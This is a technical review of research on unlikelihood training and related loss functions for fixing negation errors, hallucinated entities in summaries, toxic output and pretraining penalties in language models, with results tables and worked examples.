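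Tests of whether one sentence follows from another give stronger evidence of better understanding. After fine-tuning on RTE, a small dataset, the penalised model correctly answered 74.5% of questions containing added negations, compared with 65.5% for the original BERT. On two much larger datasets, the gains were 1.8 and 0.3 percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that long fine-tuning erased what the model had learned about negation. They did not run the control model on these tests, so it is unclear how much of the RTE gain came from the penalty.

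### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Current models still make this mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of plain and negated prompts from six existing benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and questions about images. Each negated prompt contained "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They tested six open models and two commercial ones, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to both prompts, using only pairs where it had answered the plain prompt correctly. This is a better measure than the error rate for BERT, because a model cannot score well by not knowing the answers.

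The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters did so least often and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion did so most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated itself in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

One of the six benchmarks uses unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", instead of questions. All eight models gave the same answer with and without "not" more often on these statements than on the factual questions in PopQA, another of the benchmarks. A model might reasonably read "not" as a typo in a strange question like "What is not the capital of Spain?", but that probably doesn't fully explain the repeated answers, since they were more common on the unfinished statements.

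Models tended to repeat answers they gave with higher confidence. They also gave certain answers to negated prompts more often than others. For example, a model that usually outputs "Paris" when prompted for a city that is not the capital of a given country does well on Spain and badly on France.

### Inside the prediction

Yoon and colleagues traced these errors in four of the open models, mainly the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They swapped internal values between a model's runs on the plain and negated prompts to see how the answer changed. In Gemma, the effect of "not" first reached the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of"), and from there it reached the end of the prompt, where the model forms its prediction. There it shifted the model's internal state in much the same direction for every answer. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of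 cases. At the layers they chose for comparison, subtracting the shift had a weaker effect in Qwen3.5 and almost none in Llama 3.1.

In the later layers, some attention heads then take less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others take more from "the capital of", which makes cities in general more likely. Individual neurons then make particular cities, such as Paris, more likely. The model does not work out that the answer is Madrid and then exclude it, which is how Yoon and colleagues believe people handle negation.

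When Gemma wrongly repeated an answer, the same changes were present but weaker. In one attention head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, and from 38% to 17% when it failed. Artificially strengthening the changes altered the answer in 42% of failed cases.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a competing shortcut, and Yoon and colleagues to a correction that is too weak. These explanations are hard to separate, because a correction can only be too weak relative to the support for the original answer. Yoon and colleagues checked whether the heads they had identified supported the original answer more strongly in failed cases, and did not find this in any of the four models. It is therefore still uncertain why confident answers are harder to overturn.

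### Four ways to train against repetition

Yoon and colleagues then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on 14,951 pairs from PopQA with four different losses:

- Unlikelihood training penalised each token of the original answer after the negated prompt.
- Supervised fine-tuning used likelihood training on a replacement, which was the model's answer to another question of the same type. For the capital of Spain, it might be "Paris".
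- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer that replacement to the original answer.
- Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), their own method, trained the model to match an exaggerated version of its own reaction to "not".

ALiT starts from the logits that the unmodified model gives to the first token of the answer. For each token, the target is

target = plain logit + β × (negated logit − plain logit)

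With β = 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated prompt. The training program raises β, up to a maximum of 20, until some other token scores above the original answer by the same margin that the original answer had over the next-highest token on the plain prompt.

Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 8 on the plain prompt and 6 on the negated one, while "Paris" has 4 and 5, and all other tokens have much lower logits. "Madrid" leads by 4 on the plain prompt. The targets are 8 − 2β for "Madrid" and 4 + β for "Paris", so "Paris" leads by 4 when β is 2.67. A more confident original answer has a larger lead, so it needs a larger correction. The replacement answer comes from how negation changes the model's logits, so nobody has to supply it.

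All four versions also had a loss that penalized changes to the model's answers to plain prompts. This loss is zero at the start of training and would not have changed the model by itself, so the original model is a suitable control.

The table shows how often each model changed a correct answer when the prompt was negated, and how often the new answer was of the right kind. The "both" columns give the product of these two figures, which is roughly the share of cases in which both happened.

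| Training | PopQA: changed | Right kind | Both | Other five benchmarks: changed | Right kind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 58.0% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 45.4% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 53.9% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 51.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 85.7% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 96.4% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 82.9% |

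Unlikelihood training almost eliminated repeated answers on PopQA, but the model gave a suitable new answer slightly less often than before training. On the other benchmarks, it did so only slightly more often. A test that counted only repeated answers would have ranked unlikelihood training and DPO above ALiT.

None of the methods did much harm elsewhere. The next table gives accuracy on plain prompts and the average score on four general benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics and following instructions. The last column shows the most common answer's share of the model's output within each type of question on PopQA.

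| Training | Plain prompts, PopQA | Plain prompts, other five | General benchmarks | Share of most common negated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 37.2% | 78.0% | 9.1% |
| Unlikelihood | 21.2% | 37.4% | 78.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.6% | 36.6% | 77.0% | 92.0% |
| DPO | 22.0% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 26.4% |
| ALiT | 22.1% | 37.4% | 77.7% | 13.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model give nearly the same answer to every negated question of a given type. This may be partly due to the greedy decoding that Yoon and colleagues used. They drew the replacement answers evenly from those available, so a model that learned this distribution perfectly would assign many cities about the same probability, and greedy decoding would still pick the same slightly more probable city each time.

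When the favourite answer was also the one to avoid, supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. In the remaining cases, the rate rose from 53.2% to 94.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 67.1% with ALiT. Both of ALiT's figures are below its overall rates in the first table, so the two analyses must use different averages or samples and are not directly comparable.

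### What should replace "Madrid"?

In theory, one step of the penalty on "Madrid" should mostly shift probability to the next most probable answer, which for this model was nearly always another city. But after a full training run, almost half of the new answers were of the wrong kind, probably because the penalties added up. The training questions covered only 15 types of fact, so the program penalised "Madrid" after one question, "Paris" after another and "Rome" after a third. Each penalty could spread to similar prompts, and together they would have made every common city less probable after "What is not the capital of". The loss had no term to keep cities as a group probable.

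DPO did no better, even though it trains on a preferred answer as well as a rejected one. Its loss depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and the gap can widen while both become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that preferred answers can become less probable during DPO training, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the freed probability can go to outputs that nobody preferred.

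The comparison may somewhat understate how well unlikelihood training can work. Yoon and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight, 0.01, and a weaker penalty or a shorter run might have left more answers of the right kind. They also did not add a likelihood loss on a suitable answer to the negated prompt, which could have directed the probability removed from penalized answers toward suitable ones.

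The figures for the right kind of answer depend on judgments by GPT-5.6 Luna. In a check, it agreed with people on 33 of 39 answers. But those answers came from the untrained model, which rarely gives the wrong kind of answer, and the judge and the people never agreed that an answer was of the wrong kind. The check therefore provides little evidence about how well the judge recognises the failures that unlikelihood training produced.

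The judge also did not check whether the new answer was true. This hardly matters for capitals, since any city except Madrid is a correct answer to what the capital of Spain is not. But suppose a person is both a footballer and a coach, and the model is asked what the person's occupation is not. Switching from "footballer" to "coach" would count as a success, even though both answers are wrong.

Unlikelihood training taught the penalised Gemma to react to the word "not", rather than only to suppress a list of answers. The model still gave the original answers to plain prompts, and it avoided them after negated prompts on five benchmarks that were not part of its training. The loss that protected plain answers probably helped. But the model often replaced the old answer with something unsuitable, so it had not learned to handle negation properly. Hosseini and colleagues' results on RTE are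 the best evidence of a broader improvement, but they lack a control.

A model that avoided the usual answer whenever "not" appeared would also fail on "Which city, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain?", where the answer is still Madrid. Yoon and colleagues deliberately excluded such questions, keeping only those in which the negation applied to the whole statement. Negation can also be a prefix, as in "unlikely". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed sharply between a prefix and the word "not", even when the meaning was the same.

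## Unsupported names and facts in data descriptions and summaries

A summary should contain only what its source supports, but language models often add unsupported names and facts, which researchers call hallucinations. *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an article about Jung Lee, a French writer born in Paris. A summariser based on BART, a 2019 language model, described Lee as "one of South Korea's best-known writers". This error resembles answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, because in both cases a strong association outweighs what the text says.

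### From a name to a nationality

In ordinary text, names like Jung Lee occur near "Korea" far more often than near "France", so a model can learn to link them to Korea. Fine-tuning on summaries may not undo this link. When the model summarises an article about a French person named Jung Lee, it may therefore describe them as Korean, even though the article says "French".

Ladhak and colleagues tested this by taking the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, which state each person's nationality, and replacing the person's name with one from another country. They counted a hallucination whenever the summary mentioned the nationality associated with the new name. Since only the name changed, this measures a spurious correlation directly.

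BART hallucinated in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. To test whether the associations came from pretraining, Ladhak and colleagues had BART complete "[Name] is a citizen of" before training it on summaries. It was right for 71% of Asian names but only 14% of names from the Americas. Countries with higher accuracy on this test also tended to have higher hallucination rates, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Memorised biographies are an unlikely explanation, since names from outside Wikipedia gave a similar pattern, with hallucination rates of 32% for Vietnamese names and 2% for French names.

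Another summariser, PEGASUS, hallucinated in only 4.6% of summaries with Asian names. It associated names with countries less strongly, but it also copied longer passages from the article, about eight tokens at a time compared with two for BART. A low hallucination rate can therefore mean that a model copies more, even if it still associates names with countries.

Wang and colleagues, who planted links between surnames and birth cities in synthetic data, also looked for effects of co-occurrence in existing models, including GPT-5. They measured how often names in a factual question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as names in the model's answer. When the overlap was greater, the models expressed more confidence and repeated their answers more consistently, even when they were wrong. In the group with the most overlap, most methods for detecting hallucinations were barely better than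 chance. Co-occurrence is only a rough proxy for spurious correlation, since names can also appear together because they are truly related. Still, the result suggests that developers cannot rely on a model's uncertainty to find the words to penalise. Having a source text or table helps because a program can check the output against it.

### Errors with other causes

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish output that contradicts its source from output that the source neither supports nor contradicts, which may be true. They trace the causes of hallucination to six stages of a model's development and use, from data collection to text generation, and misleading associations in the training data are only one of these causes.

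Another source of unsupported facts is the example summaries used for fine-tuning. According to *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), human-written summaries often contain facts that are missing from the source, so a model learns that adding facts is part of the task. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) trained T5-base (220 million parameters) on XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries. A program found that 21.3% of the model's summaries contained names or other entities that were missing from the article. When they retrained the model without the examples whose summaries had this fault, the rate fell to 9.4%, so over half of the problem seems to have come from those examples.

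A model can also confuse who does what, even when the people and things it mentions all appear in the source. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat in which Robert asks Pam to text him the address of a shop. One model wrote that Robert would provide the address.

Penalising unsupported words could reduce the total number of errors without weakening the link between names and nationalities.

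### False sentences about Assyrian kings

Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022) used unlikelihood training in *R2D2* to make T5-base describe tables more accurately. They got words to penalise by turning correct sentences into false ones.

One table lists Assyrian kings, and the correct answer to a question about it ends by calling Sargon the father and predecessor of Puzur-Ashur II. A program finds the names in the sentence and picks one to replace, usually one near the end. It can take the replacement from the same column of the table, which might make Sargon the predecessor of Erishum I. Or it can give the model the sentence up to the name being replaced and use the name the model writes next. In this example, the model wrote "Sargon II", the name of a later and more famous Assyrian king, so the error may itself come from co-occurrence.

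The column method produced 238,891 false sentences from the 7,325 training examples in FeTaQA, a set of questions about tables. The model's own errors produced 25,313 false sentences. Nan and colleagues applied the unlikelihood loss to the tokens of each replaced name and used ordinary likelihood training for the rest of the false sentence.

They also trained the model to detect replacements. In one version, it estimated whether each token belonged to a replaced name, and in another, it classified the sentence as a whole. They hoped that learning to tell true sentences from similar false ones would help the model write true ones.

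Replacing a name does not always make a sentence false. LogicNLG, another of their datasets, includes the results from women's figure skating at the 1964 Winter Olympics, where Regine Heitzer came second and Petra Burka third. "Regine Heitzer outranked Petra Burka" is true, and it stays true if the program replaces Burka with any skater who finished below her. It becomes false only if the replacement is the winner, Sjoukje Dijkstra. When the altered sentence is still true, the penalty teaches the model to avoid a correct statement.

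### The penalty explains most of R2D2's gain

On FeTaQA, an automatic checker judged 74.8% of answers to be supported by the source table after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.9% after training with both the penalty and the detection task. Nan and colleagues conclude that the best results require both, but their full results suggest that the penalty produced most of the improvement. The table shows the percentage of supported answers for different numbers of false sentences per training example, using the column method.

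| Added to likelihood training | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | All | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, whole sentence | 75.8 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 74.6 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Detection, each token | 74.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 75.4 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood and whole-sentence detection | 76.1 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Unlikelihood and token detection | 75.8 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 77.3 |

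Unlikelihood alone matched the 77.9% that Nan and colleagues report for the full method. On average, adding it to either detection task raised the score by about two points, while adding detection to unlikelihood raised it by at most 0.3. The results also vary by two or three points with the number of false sentences, without a clear pattern, so small differences between single runs mean little.

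The models trained only on detection are a rough control. They had further training and saw the same false sentences, but unlike the models with the penalty, they received no likelihood training on the correct parts of those sentences. A control model with that likelihood training but no penalty would show how much the training contributed.

The automatic checker makes many mistakes. When Nan and colleagues tested it, it accepted 86% of human-written answers and 36% of false versions of those answers. If it has the same error rates on the model's answers, a rise of 3.1 points in its score would correspond to about six more correct answers in every 100. Human judges found a similar improvement in a sample of 200 questions, where the share of faithful answers rose from 61.3% to 68.7%. However, they rated only the full method, not the penalty by itself.

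On LogicNLG, the judges rated 41.2% of sentences faithful, barely more than the 40.7% before. Yet the share of names that appeared in neither the table nor the human-written sentence fell by about half, from 11.4% to 5.8%. The model had learned to use names from the table, but it still made false statements about them.

On FeTaQA, R2D2 barely reduced the share of invented names, from 3.7% to 3.6%. The share of names that came from the table but did not belong in the answer was much larger, and fell from 24.9% to 23.8%. R2D2 therefore mainly helped the model choose the right entry from a table. Nan and colleagues did not measure whether any of the wrong names came from associations in the training data.

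### Fewer hallucinations, more question marks

Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to text that their T5 models had generated. For the XSum summaries, they penalised every name or other entity that a program could not find in the article, and used likelihood training on all other tokens. They also trained a T5 model to reply to online comments and penalised words that a classifier flagged as toxic. The aim here was to correct a finished model while changing it as little as possible, although developers can also penalise toxic text from the start of training.

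The penalty reduced the faults it targeted, cutting flagged hallucinations from 21.3% to 3.4% of summaries and toxic replies from 8.2% to 1.7%. But the models also began to write question marks in the middle of sentences. In one example, the original reply was "I'm sorry, but I'm not a troll", and the penalised model wrote "?? inbot" in place of "troll".

In the summaries, these stray question marks rose from 0 to 324 cases, or about one for every six flagged summaries that the penalty eliminated. In the replies, they rose from 4 to 1,122 cases, or about 5% of all replies, while the share of toxic replies fell by 6.5 percentage points.

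Only 8.2% of the summaries and 20.4% of the replies stayed exactly the same. The further likelihood training, rather than the penalty, probably caused much of this change. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity to the original output with BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences in which identical texts score 100. The summaries scored 50.3 with a penalty weight of 10 and never above 54 at any weight, even down to 0.0001, where the penalty has almost no effect. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries without flagged entities and used no penalty, only 6.7% of its summaries stayed the same.

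Negative likelihood did more harm than unlikelihood. It reduced flagged hallucinations to 3.1%, but only 1.5% of summaries stayed the same, and cases of a word repeated several times in a row rose from 76 to 1,297. One summary ended with "the" repeated many times.

### Where should the probability go?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the stray question marks to the unlikelihood loss, which is 0 once a flagged token has a probability of 0, however the model divides the probability among the other tokens. In token-level unlikelihood training on human text, the model also learns from the true next token. But a program that flags a hallucination provides no correct replacement, so only the penalty applies at that step.

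Their remedy, Targeted Negative Training, specifies the whole distribution that the model should learn. At a step with a flagged token, the training program takes the original model's probabilities, sets the flagged token's to 0 and rescales the others so that they sum to 1:

target probability of token j = original probability of j / (1 − original probability of the flagged token)

At every other step, the target is the original distribution. Among all distributions that never produce the flagged token, this target is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

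Suppose an article reports that a bank is closing branches in rural areas and mentions no country. The model has written "The bank will close branches in" and gives "Scotland" a probability of 0.60, "Wales" 0.20, "rural" 0.19 and "??" 0.01. The program flags "Scotland". The remaining probabilities total 0.40, so the targets are 0.20/0.40 = 0.500 for "Wales", 0.19/0.40 = 0.475 for "rural" and 0.01/0.40 = 0.025 for "??".

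One version of the new loss sums target × log(target/model probability) over all tokens, where a target of 0 contributes nothing. The table compares it with the unlikelihood loss for three distributions, including one in which almost all the probability has moved to "??".

| Model's distribution | Scotland | Wales | rural | ?? | Unlikelihood loss | Targeted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
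| Target | 0 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly "??" | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.970 | 0 | 3.30 |

The unlikelihood loss is 0 for both the target and the broken distribution, but the targeted loss is high for the broken one. This version of the targeted loss equals the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), plus a term that measures how much the model's division of the remaining probability differs from the target. The extra term is 0 at the start of training, so the two losses start with the same value and gradient. The term becomes important later, when updates for other examples have shifted the probabilities.

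In the example, "Wales" is as unsupported as "Scotland", but its target rises from 0.20 to 0.500 because the program hasn't flagged it. Zhang and colleagues warn that unflagged words of the same kind as the flagged ones may become more common. If the program also flags "Wales", the targets become 0.95 for "rural" and 0.05 for "??". Developers can add words as they discover them, because the order of flagging doesn't affect the final target.

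### How the remedy compares with unlikelihood

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of their method. Some use the target only at flagged steps and keep ordinary likelihood training elsewhere, as in the unlikelihood models. Others also train the model to match its original distribution at every unflagged step. The table shows results for settings that removed at least 75% of the flagged outputs.

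| Task and training | Flagged outputs | Identical outputs | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: original model | 21.3% | 100% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Summaries: unlikelihood | 3.4% | 8.2% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Summaries: target at flagged steps | 3.7% | 7.3% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
| Replies: original model | 8.2% | 100% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Replies: unlikelihood | 1.7% | 20.4% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
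| Replies: target at flagged steps | 1.9% | 22.9% | 39.2 | 23 | 1 |
| Replies: target at all steps | 1.0% | 39.6% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

The remedy's summaries were no closer to the original outputs than those from unlikelihood training, but they contained about a fifth as many stray question marks. For the replies, the version with a target at all steps was better on every measure. It removed more toxic replies, left nearly twice as many replies unchanged and produced almost no question marks.

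The two kinds of target seem to solve separate problems. A target at flagged steps removed nearly all the stray question marks from the replies, which supports Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis, but it barely changed how many replies stayed the same. That number rose only when the model also had to match its original distribution at the unflagged steps. A developer who wanted to keep unlikelihood training might therefore gain a good deal by replacing the likelihood loss on the other tokens with a loss that penalizes departures from the original model, similar to the one Hosseini and colleagues used in their work on negation.

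The advantage was less clear for a larger model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the summary experiment on a version of Google's PaLM 2 with 1 billion parameters. The remedy preserved more of the original output as long as it removed no more than about half of the hallucinations, but removing more than that was difficult. Unlikelihood and negative likelihood could remove more and stayed closer to the original outputs at those levels, but they produced many more disfluencies. The remedy also requires more memory and computation during training because the original model has to run alongside the new one.

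The same program flagged the words to penalise and later counted the hallucinations, and it checked only names and similar entities. A model can lower its count by being vague. In one example, the original summary said that the airline Aer Lingus had cancelled all flights between the UK and the Republic of Ireland. After unlikelihood training, the summary referred to "the two countries" and gave "a lack of capacity" as the reason. According to the article, the reason was poor seat sales, but the program cannot flag this error because "capacity" is not a name. The true rate of unsupported statements is therefore probably higher than 3.4% or 3.7%.

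### Flagging whole phrases in larger models

Huang and colleagues used a broader definition of an error, counting any phrase that was inconsistent with the source. Four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters wrote about 112,000 summaries of news articles and chats, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the errors. The researchers then fine-tuned the models with likelihood training on the error-free summaries and the unlikelihood loss on the marked phrases.

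Their control models received the same likelihood training without the penalty. They also tested negative likelihood and task vector negation. For task vector negation, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then added the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracted a fraction of the second's. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, out of 5, for how well summaries of chats agreed with their sources.

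| Model | Control | Negative likelihood | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Unlikelihood improved all four models relative to the control and worked best on the two smaller ones. It was also the least sensitive to its weight. Huang and colleagues divided a total weight of 1 between the two parts of the loss, and unlikelihood still helped when the penalty's share was 0.7. Negative likelihood helped only slightly at a share of 0.01, and larger shares could leave the model unable to write coherent text, as one would expect from a loss with no minimum.

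GPT-4o both marked the errors and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce text that GPT-4o scores highly. A separate scoring model, AlignScore, also gave all four models higher scores than their controls. A third measure, based on how well another model could reconstruct the source from the summary, rose for two models and fell for two. Huang and colleagues drew no conclusions from it. All three methods measure agreement with the source and might not detect stray symbols like those in T5's output.

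The marked phrases included errors of every kind, such as the confusion over who would provide the address. They made up 43% of all tokens in the 1-billion-parameter model's faulty chat summaries, so the penalty must often have fallen on words that were harmless on their own. The penalty still improved the summaries, which is encouraging for developers who cannot write a precise list of bad words.

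### Reducing nationality errors without flagging words

The experiments with unlikelihood on tables and summaries did not include a name-swapping test like that of Ladhak and colleagues, so it is unknown whether the penalty would stop a model from changing Jung Lee's nationality from French to South Korean. Researchers could test this by generating summaries of articles with swapped names and penalising any nationality that the article does not support. Since the correct nationality is in the article, the program could also supply the right word for likelihood training.

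*AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025) reduced these errors without penalizing particular words. BART converts an article into numbers and writes the summary from them. During fine-tuning, AdvSumm shifts these numbers slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains BART to still produce the reference summary. This is meant to make the summary less sensitive to small changes in the input, such as a different name.

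They tested the result on the swapped biographies by counting summaries that gave a different nationality from the article. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, their method reduced the overall error rate for BART from 5.6% to 1.8%, and the rate for Asian names from 13.4% to 4.4%. Adding paraphrased articles to the training data reduced the overall rate only to 4.0%.

The improvement came with some loss of quality. BART's ROUGE-1 score, a common measure of overlap with human-written summaries, fell from 43.5 to 40.0. Flan-T5 made few such errors to begin with, and its error rate barely changed, from 0.76% to 0.72%, while its ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.0 to 37.9. For a model like that, Gupta and colleagues' method would do more harm than good.

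## Penalising unwanted text during pretraining

Most of the experiments so far applied the penalty to a model that had already learned the fault. A developer could instead penalise unwanted text during pretraining, before the model has learned to produce it. Korbak and colleagues tested this in 2023, with models that are tiny by current standards.

### A penalty on every word of a bad sentence

They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three separate aims were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal data, and to produce Python code that follows a standard style guide. For each aim, an existing program scored the training text. One estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, another counted names, addresses and similar details in each sentence, and a third counted style violations in each line of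 code.

Sentences and lines with an acceptable score received ordinary likelihood training. In all the others, the unlikelihood loss applied to every token, with no likelihood training at all. The penalty weight was 1 for toxicity and personal data and 0.01 for code. Korbak and colleagues compared this with four other methods:

- Filtering left out documents with poor average scores and repeated the remaining ones to reach the same number of tokens.
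- Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" mark before each sentence or line and used likelihood training on everything. To generate text, the program started the model off with the "good" mark, much as Smith and Williams did with their labels for controlled generation.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplied each sentence's likelihood loss by a factor that grew exponentially with its score.
- Advantage-weighted regression did the same, but first subtracted the score that the model expected at each token.

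Conditional training gave the best trade-off between clean output and general ability. The team measured general ability by how closely a model's probabilities matched those of the much larger GPT-3. Conditional training cut the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was competitive and produced the tidiest code, while the two reward-weighted methods helped only slightly. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity substantially but had little effect on personal data or code style.

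### Hard to provoke, but worse at reading

The team also had another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, it used the more successful prompts as examples for new ones. The unlikelihood model was the hardest to provoke into toxic replies. The most effective prompts against the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and about 0.008 for unlikelihood. However, the unlikelihood model was the easiest to provoke into producing personal data.

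The toxicity penalty also made the model much worse at predicting the last word of a passage. The table shows the models' scores after Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned them on eight language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable.

| Pretraining | Toxicity: average of eight tasks | Toxicity: film reviews | Personal data: average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
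| Ordinary | 72.1 | 89.0 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 87.2 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 81.9 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 84.8 | 70.1 |

On film reviews, the unlikelihood model scored lowest, even below the reward-weighted model, whose overall average was ten points lower. Perhaps this is because harsh reviews share many words with toxic sentences, though nobody tested this. The damage also makes the model's resistance to provocation harder to interpret, because a model that follows ordinary passages badly may also fail to follow an insult. The team did not check whether its replies to the adversarial prompts made sense.

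### Harmless words in toxic sentences

Most of the words in a toxic sentence are harmless by themselves, but a sentence-wide penalty falls on all of them. Zhang and colleagues instead penalised only the flagged words in toxic replies. The sentence-wide penalty used by Korbak and colleagues may also have fallen on many harmless sentences. They list a toxicity threshold of 0.00078. If this is a probability, as seems likely, the model was penalised for any sentence with more than a 0.08% chance of being toxic.

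Suppose 100 training sentences begin "Everybody knows that" and continue with either "women" or "cats". Eighty are harmless and split evenly between the two words. Twenty are toxic, and 18 of those are about women. Ordinary training gives "women" a probability of 0.58. Filtering out the toxic sentences lowers this to 0.50, as does conditional training with the "good" mark.

When only two words are possible, penalising one has the same effect as likelihood training on the other. Unlikelihood training with α = 1 therefore treats the 18 toxic sentences about women as if they were about cats, and the other two as if they were about women. The probability of "women" becomes (40 + 2)/100 = 0.42, lower than in the harmless sentences. If toxic sentences begin this way on internet forums but never in news articles, the model will mention women less often in forum-style text than in news-style text.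 This is a new spurious correlation, because the harmless text contains no such difference.

Korbak and colleagues did not measure this effect. They tested toxicity, general ability and output variety, but did not compare social groups or check the probabilities of harmless words. They do warn that filtering can amplify existing social biases, citing two papers from 2021, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Filtering causes this harm if the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences about a group, and penalising the same sentences could make it worse.

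Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B, an open model, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier labelled each Reddit sentence as non-toxic, possibly toxic or definitely toxic. The table shows perplexity on new text (lower is better).

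| Treatment of the Reddit text | Non-toxic Reddit text | General text |
|---|---|---|
| None included | 18.78 | not reported |
| Non-toxic sentences only | 17.19 | 10.82 |
| Likelihood training on everything | 17.41 | 10.83 |
| No loss on possibly or definitely toxic sentences | 17.14 | 10.82 |
| Unlikelihood on definitely toxic sentences | 17.91 | 10.83 |

The third and fifth models differed only in their treatment of the definitely toxic sentences, which made up less than 1% of the training text. Penalising these sentences made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text but not general text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty steered the model away from anything that resembles Reddit. We would expect this kind of side effect from the example, although they did not report which words became less probable. They had also tried penalising the possibly toxic sentences, but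 this slightly reduced performance.

Removing the loss from toxic sentences, without penalising them, avoided this harm. Those sentences still served as context for later ones, but the model was not trained to produce them. Both this model and the unlikelihood model generated less toxic text and recognised toxicity better than the model trained with likelihood on everything.

A narrower penalty did not cause this damage in a second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors while discouraging it from writing the authors' names. After ordinary training, 34.3% of its answers contained a name. This fell to 4.1% when they removed the loss on names and 1.5% when they penalised names. The share of questions answered fully correctly was similar under these two methods, at 20.8% and 22.3% respectively, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training.

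### Contrasting a bad word with a likely alternative

Sentence-wide penalties also leave open what the model should write instead. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, addressed this in fine-tuning by adapting the contrastive loss of Jiang and colleagues. That loss needs the correct next token, which a toxic example does not provide. CRINGE instead samples an alternative from the model's own most probable tokens, excluding the bad one. The loss is

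log(1 + exp(z_bad − z_alternative))

where z is a token's logit. Training lowers the bad token's logit and raises the alternative's.

Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot on good and bad examples. Classifiers then judged whether its replies to toxic messages were safe and whether its replies in other conversations avoided contradictions.

| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
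|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

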